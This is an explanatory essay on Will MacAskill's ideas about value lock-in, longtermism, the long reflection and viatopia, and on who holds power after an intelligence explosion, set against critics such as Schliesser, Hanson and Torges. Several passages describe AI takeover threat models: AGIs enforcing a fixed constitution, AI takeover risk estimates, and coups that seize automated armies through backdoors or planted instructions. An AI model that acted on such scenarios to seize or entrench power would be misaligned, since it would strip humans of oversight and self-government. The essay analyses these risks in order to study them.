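# Will MacAskill on value lock-in, pluralism and legitimate power after an intelligence explosion

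## How values could become fixed

William MacAskill is a British moral philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways to help others. According to Forethought's profile *William MacAskill*, he was an associate professor at Oxford before joining Forethought, a research organisation, and he co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Global Priorities Institute. In his best-known book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that future people count morally, that there could be very many of them, and that people alive now can make their lives go better.

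Much of the book concerns value lock-in, an event after which one value system, or a narrow set of them, persists for an extremely long time. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could cause such an event this century, and that the values dominant at the time might be bad.

A decision or a distribution of power can be bad because the process was unfair or because the resulting future has little value. Whether the process was fair depends on who consented, who got a hearing, and who can hold the powerful to account. The two judgments can conflict, since every government on Earth might freely sign a treaty that leaves the world mediocre for a million years, and a usurper might happen to impose excellent values. MacAskill reasons about lock-in mostly in terms of outcomes. The philosopher Eric Schliesser objects on grounds of process. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he writes that MacAskill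 and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. This objection would hold even if the movement's values were the right ones. Schliesser repeats it in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), while granting that MacAskill has good intentions.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill assesses the long-run importance of an event by multiplying three quantities:

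value = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the extent to which it depended on a few specific actions, without which it would have come about much later or never. Early hunters wiped out the glyptodonts, giant armoured relatives of the armadillo, about 12,000 years ago. The loss will last until the end of the universe, but MacAskill guesses that it was not very contingent, because some other band of hunters would have killed the last of them anyway. *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë hadn't.

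In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) express this idea as a formula. Significance and persistence together give the value of a feature of the world, and contingency gives the part of that value due to a particular choice. The paper presents the formula as a useful heuristic and allows that other methods may suit other cases.

Lock-in matters so much in this scheme because it can greatly increase persistence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign gives a society better values, worth 10 units a year, which last 1,000 years. Without the campaign, the society would have lacked them for a fifth of that time, a contingency of 0.2. The campaign is then worth 10 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 units. If the society locks its values in so that they last a million years, and contingency stays at 0.2, the total rises to 2,000,000. Even a 1%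 chance of lock-in raises expected persistence from 1,000 years to 10,990, about elevenfold.

Persistence times contingency is the number of years the campaign adds, which is 200 in the first case and 200,000 in the second. But if the same values would have won 200 years later without any campaign, and then stuck, contingency drops to 0.0002 and the campaign is again worth 2,000 units, even with lock-in. The argument therefore holds only if the world could have settled on different values.

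### Abolition and the cooling glass

MacAskill's main evidence that moral change can be contingent is the abolition of slavery. He holds that changed moral attitudes did more to end slavery than the economic causes people often cite, and that those attitudes owed a good deal to a small number of campaigners, including the eighteenth-century Quaker Benjamin Lay. The historian David Eltis argues that the spread of liberal ideas made abolition very likely, because a society that believes in equal rights comes under pressure to be consistent. MacAskill answers that modern societies tolerate glaring inconsistencies for a long time, such as being outraged by cruelty to dogs and cats while billions of animals suffer in factory farms. He sides with the historian Christopher Brown, who called the British antislavery movement "a historical accident", and thinks slavery might still exist today if that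 movement had not arisen.

*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, argues that MacAskill's history of abolition is badly done. It objects that he dismisses Eric Williams, whose 1944 book tied the end of slavery to its falling profitability under capitalism, without engaging with the argument. MacAskill cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. MacAskill also takes his portrait of Lay from the historian Marcus Rediker but leaves out Lay's rejection of the values of the marketplace, which is central to Rediker's account. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, says MacAskill also omits the leaders of the Haitian revolution, the role of war, and the compensation of slaveowners.

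The misuse of Blackburn is the more serious complaint, because MacAskill's argument depends on the economic explanation being wrong. Lay's politics change the picture of what motivated him, but the role of a campaigner hostile to commerce can be just as contingent as any other campaigner's. MacAskill does not return to the dispute in his 2025 essay on lock-in.

A simpler objection accepts his account of the history. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the journal *Utilitas*, points out that in other rights movements many people had the same ideas at around the same time, which suggests that any one campaign brings reform forward by decades. Even if we generously suppose that the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, that would be a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is a tiny fraction of a million. In the formula's terms, abolition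 has great significance and perhaps great persistence, but its contingency over the long run could be close to zero.

MacAskill's reply has to be that the past is a poor guide, and the book's central metaphor suggests as much. He compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools and sets. His model is China, where Confucians, Legalists, Daoists and Mohists competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought and philosophical culture could have taken any of several forms. By the Song dynasty, that culture had become much harder to change. MacAskill calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity" and believes the whole world is now in its own Hundred Schools period.

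Schliesser doubts both sides of MacAskill's comparison between the present and the Hundred Schools period. MacAskill offers no measure of how plastic a society is, and elsewhere in the book he describes the present as homogeneous, with something like a single global culture. The Hundred Schools period was also the Warring States period, and Schliesser suggests that Chinese thought stayed plural because there was no empire. If so, someone who fears rigidity should study the institutions that prevent empire. MacAskill looks chiefly to technology, but technology can also add to the variety of ideas, as writing did.

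Schliesser also doubts the economics behind the later rigidity. MacAskill's case that progress will slow relies on growth models in which a shrinking population produces fewer new ideas. The economist Chad Jones, whose work MacAskill cites, warned that one such result was not a forecast.

MacAskill has since moved somewhat closer to Schliesser on what could fix values. His 2025 list of causes includes a global concentration of power. He also no longer relies on falling populations, and now expects AI to speed up invention until little remains to discover. He still gives no measure of how easily values can change. His claim that they can still change today rests on the observation that rival worldviews compete and none has won.

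### An AI with a constitution to enforce

In the 2022 book, MacAskill put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within fifty years at no lower than 10%. AGI is AI that can learn and perform as wide a range of tasks as people can. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025), he cited a forecast of a 77% chance by 2045. He expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid growth in AI capability driven largely by AI doing research. This may lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain.

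Until now, rulers have been unable to fix their values permanently because they die, they cannot choose their successors' values, and the institutions they leave behind drift from their purposes. Software directly removes the first limit, since an AI can move to new machines as hardware wears out, and an exact copy has exactly the same goals. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained a close imitation of it, and then staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

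MacAskill's more carefully worked-out route to lock-in is through institutions, and comes from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose that one power dominates the world and wants to preserve some constitution indefinitely. It first builds an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It then either lets the AGI run the country or designs every military and police machine to obey the constitution, defer to the AGI when in doubt, and stop anyone from building machines loyal to something else. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The AGIs doing the daily work keep learning, and their goals might drift, so the regime periodically reloads the stored original and has it check its successors. MacAskill compares this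 to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means.

The economist Robin Hanson had raised doubts on the day the book came out, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values change a great deal, and software is also immortal but degrades over time. He adds that immortality doesn't bring about a takeover, since a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Hanson concludes that MacAskill needs a power that first holds its own values steady and then imposes them everywhere. He says the only scenario MacAskill offers for this is "foom", in which a single AI very quickly outgrows everyone else, and he thinks that unlikely.

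Storing the original AGI does address the problem of stability, because it can be brought back unchanged to audit later systems, which a firm cannot do with its founder. But MacAskill assumes that the AGI has the intended goals to begin with. The procedure also relies on the original to judge cases that its makers never imagined, and even a perfectly preserved way of judging may give strange results in a world a thousand years on.

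MacAskill argues that a small lead soon becomes decisive if capabilities grow faster than exponentially, so a takeover wouldn't require anything as sudden as foom. He also describes ways values could be locked in without a single ruler. One country could entrench a constitution within its own borders. Two rivals could bind themselves by a treaty that AGIs enforce, provided each could verify the goals of the other's AGIs, which would take large advances in interpreting an AI's weights. If defence becomes much easier than attack, as it might between star systems, the first division of territory could last.

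These cases also answer an objection from Schliesser, who said the Finnveden argument assumes that most of the world's great powers agree to set up a common institution, and called this a utopian faith in world peace. A hegemon or a stalemate would be enough without such an agreement. The remaining disagreement between Hanson and MacAskill is largely about speed, since MacAskill's routes to a single dominant power still involve an intelligence explosion.

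A regime need not have all of this machinery in place at the start. It could reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, where each period in power helps it secure a longer one. A world government that can count on ten years in power uses them to make the next twenty very likely, then uses those twenty to secure forty, and so on. Ten such periods add up to more than 10,000 years. For this to work, the risk of failure has to fall with each extension. If each step succeeds with 90% probability, the chance of getting through all ten is only about 35%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as more steps are added. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at every step, the chance of never failing is about 81%. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to fall: better forecasting, fewer surprises from new inventions, and the ability to design the preferences of later generations,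 who would then support the regime without surveillance.

### Lock-in as reduced uncertainty

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers two definitions of "lock-in" and finds both too narrow. The strict one, a state from which nobody can escape, misses the central case of a dictator who could change course on any day of a million-year rule but never does. The second, a society whose present state will very probably persist, excludes one stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. It also excludes a society that passes a moment that largely settles how things end up, even though much keeps changing afterwards. This could happen if either the United States or China emerged from the race to superintelligence as the sole great power.

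He therefore adopts Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time and much less afterwards. For values, this means that powerful actors could have ended up with many different values before that time, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. "Notable" and "much less" are matters of degree, so no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker kinds of influence. MacAskill accepts this and makes persistent path-dependence his main concept. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

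The new definition lets him put a number on the claim. MacAskill's view is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Write V for the value of the future, and the standard decomposition is:

Var(V) = E[Var(V | events to 2100)] + Var(E[V | events to 2100])

The first term is the variance that will remain, on average, in 2100. If that is two thirds of today's, then the events of this century account for the other third, and would typically move the expected value of the future up or down by about 0.58 of a standard deviation (the square root of one third). MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to things other than human extinction or AI taking control from humanity, so those two dangers together would make up less than a sixth of the total variance. He gives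 the estimate as his own judgement, without deriving it from a model. On his figures, most of what matters about the future will still be undecided in 2100, which is a much milder claim than the image of glass that sets once suggests.

### Whether effects wash out

Many people who accept that the far future matters doubt that anyone can steer it, because they think the effects of our actions fade over long enough periods. They often make an exception for extinction, which is permanent, and conclude that longtermists should work on preventing it and little else.

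MacAskill begins with the exception, human extinction. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are roughly even, there is about a one in four chance that the region stays empty. Preventing human extinction is then worth perhaps 75% less than it first seems, provided the replacements would be as good as we are on average. AI takeover also poses a problem for the objector. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation, so anyone who calls takeover bad for the long term is already claiming that some lasting civilisations are predictably better than others.

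What hangs on the dispute shows up in a formula from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi. An existential catastrophe, in their usage, is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Let P be the probability of avoiding one and K the expected value of the future if we do. The gain from an action x over a baseline b is:

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

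The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving world better. If nothing short of catastrophe has a lasting effect, the second term is zero. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but locks in more authoritarian control, which lowers the future's value by 5% at all later times. With the baseline value set at 1, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world is worse off.

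The book proposed a long reflection, a stable period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objected that any central power strong enough to protect such a period, or to limit competition between nations, could itself freeze values, and that MacAskill had not considered this danger. By 2026 MacAskill was using the same kind of danger as a premise, as in the example above.

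To show that the second term is not zero, MacAskill has to explain why the future should be more stable than the past. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably until the ball settles in one slot. Deaths, invasions, new inventions and leaders' mistakes have all upset the established order, and he argues that advanced technology could put an end to each of these. Plant finds this suspiciously close to special pleading, since people always think their own time is special, and notes that MacAskill once argued against the idea that we live at the hinge of history. But Plant allows that past failure would matter less if someone could identify what is different now. The 2025 list of mechanisms does identify differences, though how persuasive it is depends on how far one expects AGI to do what MacAskill thinks it will.

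In her Asterisk review of *What We Owe The Future*, the journalist Kelsey Piper believes that people can predictably affect future lives, but not by the routes MacAskill describes in the book. The examples of abolitionists and Confucians show that changes in values can have long-lasting effects, but not that a reformer can predict the direction of those effects, which is harder to establish.

MacAskill's reply is strongest on the question of who holds power. He argues that the people likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator need never hear an opposing argument. We can therefore say in advance that preventing a dictatorship improves the odds of a good future. His case is much weaker for the spread of particular moral ideas. His best example is the American founders, whose liberal values have lasted some 250 years and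 might last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AGIs enforce.

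## What should be kept open, and for how long

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes as a remedy a morally exploratory world, a society arranged so that people try out competing moral views and the better ones win out over time. Such a society keeps as many options open as it can and resists small lock-ins as well as global ones. Different communities live by different rules, and others can see the results. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a friendly review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, mentions his support for charter cities, which have different laws from the country around them. He also supports fairly free migration, partly because when people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that the second is better.

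A society can spread its values by having more children, growing richer or defeating its neighbours, but MacAskill denies that any of this makes the values better. In passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says that moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and persuasion based on them. He therefore wants to protect at least "certain forms" of free speech and to discourage lying and brainwashing, above all by people in power. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far, or that it will in future. MacAskill's main historical example, the abolition of slavery, gives Hanson some support, since slavery in the United States ended only after a civil war.

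### Pluralism as a way of finding out

MacAskill defends moral pluralism mainly because we are probably wrong about ethics and need a way to find out, rather than because people are entitled to live by their own convictions, even mistaken ones. Reason quotes him asking "how can we build a society such that, over time, our moral views improve", which he calls the primary question. He also wants people to act on those views more often and the world to become more just. He thinks exploration is good because it makes better values more likely to prevail.

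MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He concluded that we are very far from the moral truth and should not lock in Western values. He also writes, in a passage Schliesser quotes, that we need heretics who can endure ridicule "in order to drive forward moral progress".

*The Last Step*, an essay on a personal website, offers a little evidence the other way. It cites MacAskill's remark that a future of happy clones could fall far short of ideal, and infers that diversity matters to him apart from anyone's welfare. But a society could contain many kinds of life under a single settled morality, so the remark doesn't show that he values moral disagreement for its own sake.

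A conservative and a radical can both agree to defend pluralism as a means, provided each admits that they might be wrong. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022) brings out this advantage. The reviewer worries that we might fight to lock in principles that turn out to be badly flawed, and thinks MacAskill has roughly the right answer, which is to promote meta-values (broad dispositions that help a society to improve morally) and avoid betting everything on one political, sexual or religious morality. The reviewer's modest aim is for the best views to prevail, or at least views that aren't abhorrent, so that lock-in will do less damage if it happens anyway.

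Many people don't regard their deepest convictions as open to revision. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser borrows from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas the idea that people have a basic interest in not having to act against their conscience. MacAskill wants to preserve "a plurality of values" to avoid an early lock-in. Schliesser replies that accepting deep moral disagreement also requires tolerating people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk. He expects such people to find some of MacAskill's aims repugnant, such as MacAskill's views on human enhancement, and to respond with indignation and then political resistance.

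MacAskill offers a partial reply in the passage Schliesser criticises, where he says it would be best to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, and to do so openly. A closed religious community gains as much as anyone from the assurance that lock-in won't happen, and political experiments could give it somewhere to live by its own rules. But MacAskill defends this assurance by its consequences. It keeps flawed values from becoming permanent, and it gives rivals less reason to cut corners on AI safety or go to war. If humanity became confident that it had found the right values, this argument would give it no reason to go on tolerating the community, whereas Kukathas's argument would.

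### The lock-in paradox

Keeping values open requires rules, and somebody has to stop people from repealing them. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because preventing a thorough lock-in of values requires locking in some institutions and ideas. It resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society may have to suppress those who would end tolerance. MacAskill accepts the paradox because he thinks having no rules would be worse. He expects that the ideologies that build the most military power and try to eliminate their competitors would then suppress all the others.

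One of his proposed rules would stop any culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer all the rest. He suggests this might take international laws against any single country becoming too populous, and compares them to antitrust law. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the comparison fails. Antitrust law in America and Europe allows a company to be a monopoly but forbids certain unfair ways of becoming one, and some kinds of conduct afterwards. An equivalent rule for countries would let them grow through births and immigration but not through slavery.

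A rule that bans attacking others takes effect only when somebody attacks, and by then the attacker may be strong enough to defeat whoever enforces it. A rule that caps population acts earlier but intrudes much further into people's lives. The post suggests that the United States and its close allies might already be able to conquer the world, so a cap could require them to halt immigration at once, and perhaps to deport people. We could then no longer use migration to judge which societies are better, because the most attractive ones would have stopped admitting immigrants. If births pushed a population over the cap, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce it without atrocities.

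MacAskill mentions international norms or laws but doesn't say who would enforce them. As Hanson warned, a world body strong enough to restrain the strongest country could itself dominate everyone. The weaker countries could instead enforce the rules together, much as European states often joined forces against one that threatened to dominate the continent. This needs no central power, but it works only while the weaker countries together are stronger than the strongest one, and an intelligence explosion could quickly change that. Schliesser's complaint that MacAskill neglects the institutions that sustain pluralism is strongest on this question of enforcement.

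It is just as hard to decide how many votes should be needed to change the ban. If there were ten blocs of countries and repeal took six votes, six blocs could repeal the ban and divide up the other four. If repeal took all ten votes, one bloc that profits from the ban could keep it forever, even if the other nine had found something better. A threshold of eight would make both abuses harder, but both would still be possible. An expiry date wouldn't help much, because would-be conquerors could refuse to renew the ban.

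MacAskill can fairly say that a fixed rule of this kind leaves far more open than a fixed set of values, since liberals and Confucians could both live under it. But the rule isn't neutral, because it makes the division of the world into separate powers permanent, and a broad version would protect a cruel regime from outsiders who might otherwise overthrow it.

### The long reflection

MacAskill's ideal is the long reflection, which he has promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, and would put off settling other star systems until the reflection was over. MacAskill says in the book that this would be worth spending many centuries on. He thinks anything like it is unlikely to happen, but offers it as something to approximate.

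How long it is worth waiting depends on what can go wrong in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's values have a 30% chance of being good enough to fix forever, and that reflection would raise the chance to 60%. Count a future with good values as 1 and any other as 0. Acting now is then worth 0.3. If h is the yearly risk that somebody seizes power or the system freezes, reflecting for T years is worth:

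0.6 × (1 − h)ᵀ

At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, a century of reflection is worth about 0.59. Ten thousand years is worth about 0.22, which is less than acting now. The two break even at around 6,900 years of reflection.

Hanson in effect argues that the risk is high because of what the project requires. In a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, he wrote that ordinary life constantly produces practically irreversible changes. Many people's small choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they add up to something that a society could undo only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says that such a system would deserve to be called world government. People would also get used to a static world, and many would come to think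 it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep the regime in place, perhaps forever.

In a comment on the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the dispute to a difference in values. He says Hanson has no strong interest in making the distant future good by current standards, so Hanson naturally dislikes a plan with that aim. That may explain Hanson's attitude, but it doesn't answer his argument about the veto, which should worry anyone who does want to steer the future.

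Ord has a better reply, which Hanson quotes. Ord also fears a world government with a single point of control, because it could become totalitarian or lock in bad values. He prefers the minimum of binding constraints needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But he proposes that minimum to prevent catastrophe, and he also thinks steps such as genetically improving human biology should wait for reflection. Preventing genetic improvement everywhere would take much more than the minimum.

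A milder proposal is easier to defend. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay by a colleague of MacAskill's at Forethought, reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan and concedes that freezing progress for 1,000 years isn't tenable. It calls only for careful thought before decisions of cosmic scale, especially about settling and transforming other star systems. Hanson, too, allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times. The two sides are close to agreeing on postponing a few specific acts, but many other kinds of change could still become irreversible.

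A pause might also make people worse at thinking. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, war, trade and scarcity punish groups that misunderstand the world. Without those pressures, ideas would spread because they are fun to believe or stigmatise non-believers. In an economy without growth, people could gain only at one another's expense, so moral argument would turn into propaganda for a larger share. The post argues that losing these pressures would harm ethics as well as engineering, because practical work trains habits of careful reasoning that moral philosophy also needs.

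This objection assumes that the long reflection would be hostile to growth, which is an interpretation by the post's own account. That interpretation fits poorly with the rest of the book, in which, according to Reason, MacAskill rejects a no-growth society as unsustainable and says stagnation may be among the biggest sources of risk of extinction or permanent collapse. The objection is stronger against the delay in settling space, which MacAskill does want and which would eventually limit available resources.

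### Viatopia

MacAskill has since presented the long reflection as one possible form of a broader idea, viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes this as an intermediate condition that puts society on course for a nearly best future, without saying in advance what that future is.

MacAskill contrasts the idea with two familiar approaches. Utopians work out an ideal end state and aim for it. He thinks they have a bad record, because each generation's perfect society has looked appalling to later ones. Others try to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism. MacAskill sees much merit in this but thinks it fails when many huge problems arise at once and somebody has to rank them. His example is the choice between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing down to invest in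 wisdom and security.

MacAskill's provisional list includes some features that would be useful whatever a society's aims. He models these on John Rawls's primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, they could include material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to trade and to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Other features help a society choose its direction. Such a society keeps a wide variety of futures possible, encourages people to reflect on their values, and deliberates in a way that lets better arguments win. Its decision-making helps people realise their values, and it is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

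Viatopia's steering features are largely those of the morally exploratory world MacAskill described in 2022. He has added wealth, knowledge and safety as explicit aims. A viatopia also need not involve a long halt, which removes much of the worry about stagnation. The lock-in paradox remains, because a society that keeps its options open but makes its own structure hard to overturn still has to decide who may change that structure.

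So far, the concept of viatopia gives little help with MacAskill's own example of whether to speed up or slow down AI. Abundance and technology are reasons to speed up, safety and reflection are reasons to slow down, and he assigns no weights to them. It is also hard to know when a society qualifies as a viatopia. He compares viatopia to the education that helps a teenager with no career plan, and to the high ground that lost travellers should climb. We know that education helps because we have seen many teenagers grow up, but nobody has seen a civilisation reach a nearly best future. Each feature of viatopia looks sensible, but we have no historical evidence on whether together they would be enough.

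### Learning and becoming

The most direct published criticism of viatopia concerns how long reflection takes. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, observes that the estimates have shrunk. In 2018 MacAskill spoke of perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview of a million years. According to the current description of viatopia, reflection might not need to last very long, given how much thinking superintelligence could do. Torges has the impression that people in the field seriously consider reflection lasting weeks or months. *For A Deep Reflection* is more cautious, and suggests that at some point AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000 years.

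Torges thinks these estimates rest on a confusion between learning and becoming. Learning means reaching more accurate beliefs, and AI can speed it up enormously, although people who want to understand the results rather than defer to them will need more time. Becoming means changing what one values. Suppose an AI runs many simulations of a man and reports that he would give up his desire for revenge if he became a more whole person. Different ways of simulating a wiser version of him may give different answers, and none has special authority. Even if they all agreed, he would still want revenge after hearing the report, because he has not been through the process that would change him.

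Predicting his actual choice doesn't help either. An accurate prediction must stay true after he hears it, so either he would have made that choice anyway or hearing the prediction caused it. He could hand the decision to an AI, but he would still have to choose between one that serves his present values and one that serves the values he might come to have. Torges adds that objective moral facts, if they exist, wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a person can learn such a fact and not be moved by it. AI can help as a mentor or friend does, but the engagement and practice involved happen on the timescale of a human life.

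*For A Deep Reflection* offers some grounds for a reply. It presents reflection as a way to prevent grave errors, such as taking factory farming to other planets, and argues that careful thought improves decisions even if morality isn't objective. Some of these errors rest partly on false beliefs, such as those about what animals feel, which AI could correct quickly. But Torges's argument still holds for values, because a person may know exactly how much a pig suffers and still not care. A government might learn within months which planets it could settle, while its citizens might still need decades to decide whether to fill them with people, digital minds or nothing.

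Torges's argument does not support the old figure of 10,000 years. If becoming takes about as long as a human life, about sixty years of reflection might be enough for the people who begin it. In the invented example above, sixty years of reflection would lose less than 1% of its value at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. At a yearly risk of 1 in 100, the loss would be about 45%, and reflecting would be barely better than acting at once. The yearly risk would depend largely on who held power during those sixty years.

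## Who should hold power when superintelligence arrives

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask who is likely to hold power during the transition to superintelligence, and what people could do beforehand to change that. They disagree with the many people who expect superintelligence and think everything depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Even if alignment succeeds, someone will control the aligned systems, and a would-be tyrant has good reason to want systems that obey.

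### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. By their figures for early 2025, human research effort was growing about 4% a year, the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, the two AI trends would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does little of the research, but once AI does as much as people do, it mostly determines how fast the total grows.

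Extra research brings diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which is still far below the projected growth. The weaker step is the assumption that AI will match human researchers, which they thought fairly likely within a decade or two.

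People and institutions wouldn't speed up to match. If the events of the last century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

### Four routes to concentrated power

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with an automated army and bureaucracy that obeyed him would no longer depend on them. This route removes an existing check on tyranny more directly than the others.

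Automated forces would also make coups easier. A foreign enemy, a sitting leader, or an insider at the company that built the forces could take control of them through hidden backdoors, planted instructions or a cyberattack. If robots can build factories that build more robots, a leading company might build an army from scratch.

Power could also concentrate without violence. If AI replaces most labour, income goes mainly to the owners of capital and land, and that ownership is already far more unequal than income. Economic gaps between countries could widen too. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and one is six months ahead. While output doubles every year, the leader's economy is about 1.4 times the size of its rival's. If growth speeds up until output doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times the size. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that autocracies would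 do well in such a race, because they can force their citizens to save and can ignore environmental rules.

A leader could then make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns, such as sites for solar farms on the high seas. It could do this without attacking anyone and perhaps without breaking any law. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined a country that surrounds the Sun with solar farms. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a rival that later caught up in technology would still be far outmatched.

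*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will come to control humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and someone solves alignment. If there were a 50% chance of both conditions being met, this scenario would contribute about 12 percentage points to the overall risk. The ranges are wide, and the 23% figure combines gut estimates with the results of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

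More than half of that risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely scenarios, an autocracy pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or an elected leader allies with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. If that is right, safeguards against rogue executives would leave most of the risk unaddressed.

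### Why power-sharing can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against waiting for an aligned superintelligence to advise on how to share power, though they accept this approach for many other problems. AI of intermediate ability might be enough for a coup, and whoever won would then control the superintelligence that came later. They expect the risk of such a coup to arrive before the risk of AI takeover, since seizing power is easier for an AI when powerful people help it. Institutions also take time to change, because political terms and treaty negotiations last for years.

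Some readers reject the whole agenda because they think takeover by misaligned AI is the default outcome and nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned. On this view, humans will never get to argue over who controls it, and the right policy is to stop anyone from building it. MacAskill told Wiblin that he put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, so the disagreement is largely about how high that risk is.

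Moorhouse has replied that the risk of AI takeover affects the importance of other work less than one might think. If the risk is 60% rather than 1%, preventing takeover becomes sixty times as important, but the chance that humans stay in control falls only from 99% to 40%. Work on the other problems therefore keeps about 40% of its importance, provided progress is equally easy in both cases. At a 90% risk it would keep only about a tenth, and someone who believes the risk is that high has good reason to work on little besides preventing takeover. Moorhouse has also conceded that he and MacAskill perhaps should have emphasized the option of a pause more.

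### Bargaining before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most distinctive reason for acting early is that nobody yet knows who will reach superintelligence first. They suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Both might agree, because each would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

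The two options have the same expected size, so this is true only of a party for whom extra resources matter less and less. Suppose that the value of a share s is its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A country with probability p of winning everything values the race at p, and will accept a guaranteed share if:

√s ≥ p, or s ≥ p²

If the rivals have a 60% and a 40% chance of winning, they will accept shares as small as 36% and 16%. Together these take up 52%, leaving 48% to divide, so a deal can make both better off than racing would. But if each thinks its own chance is 80%, each demands 64%, and no division can satisfy both. Two equally confident rivals can strike a deal only if neither puts its chance of winning above about 71%.

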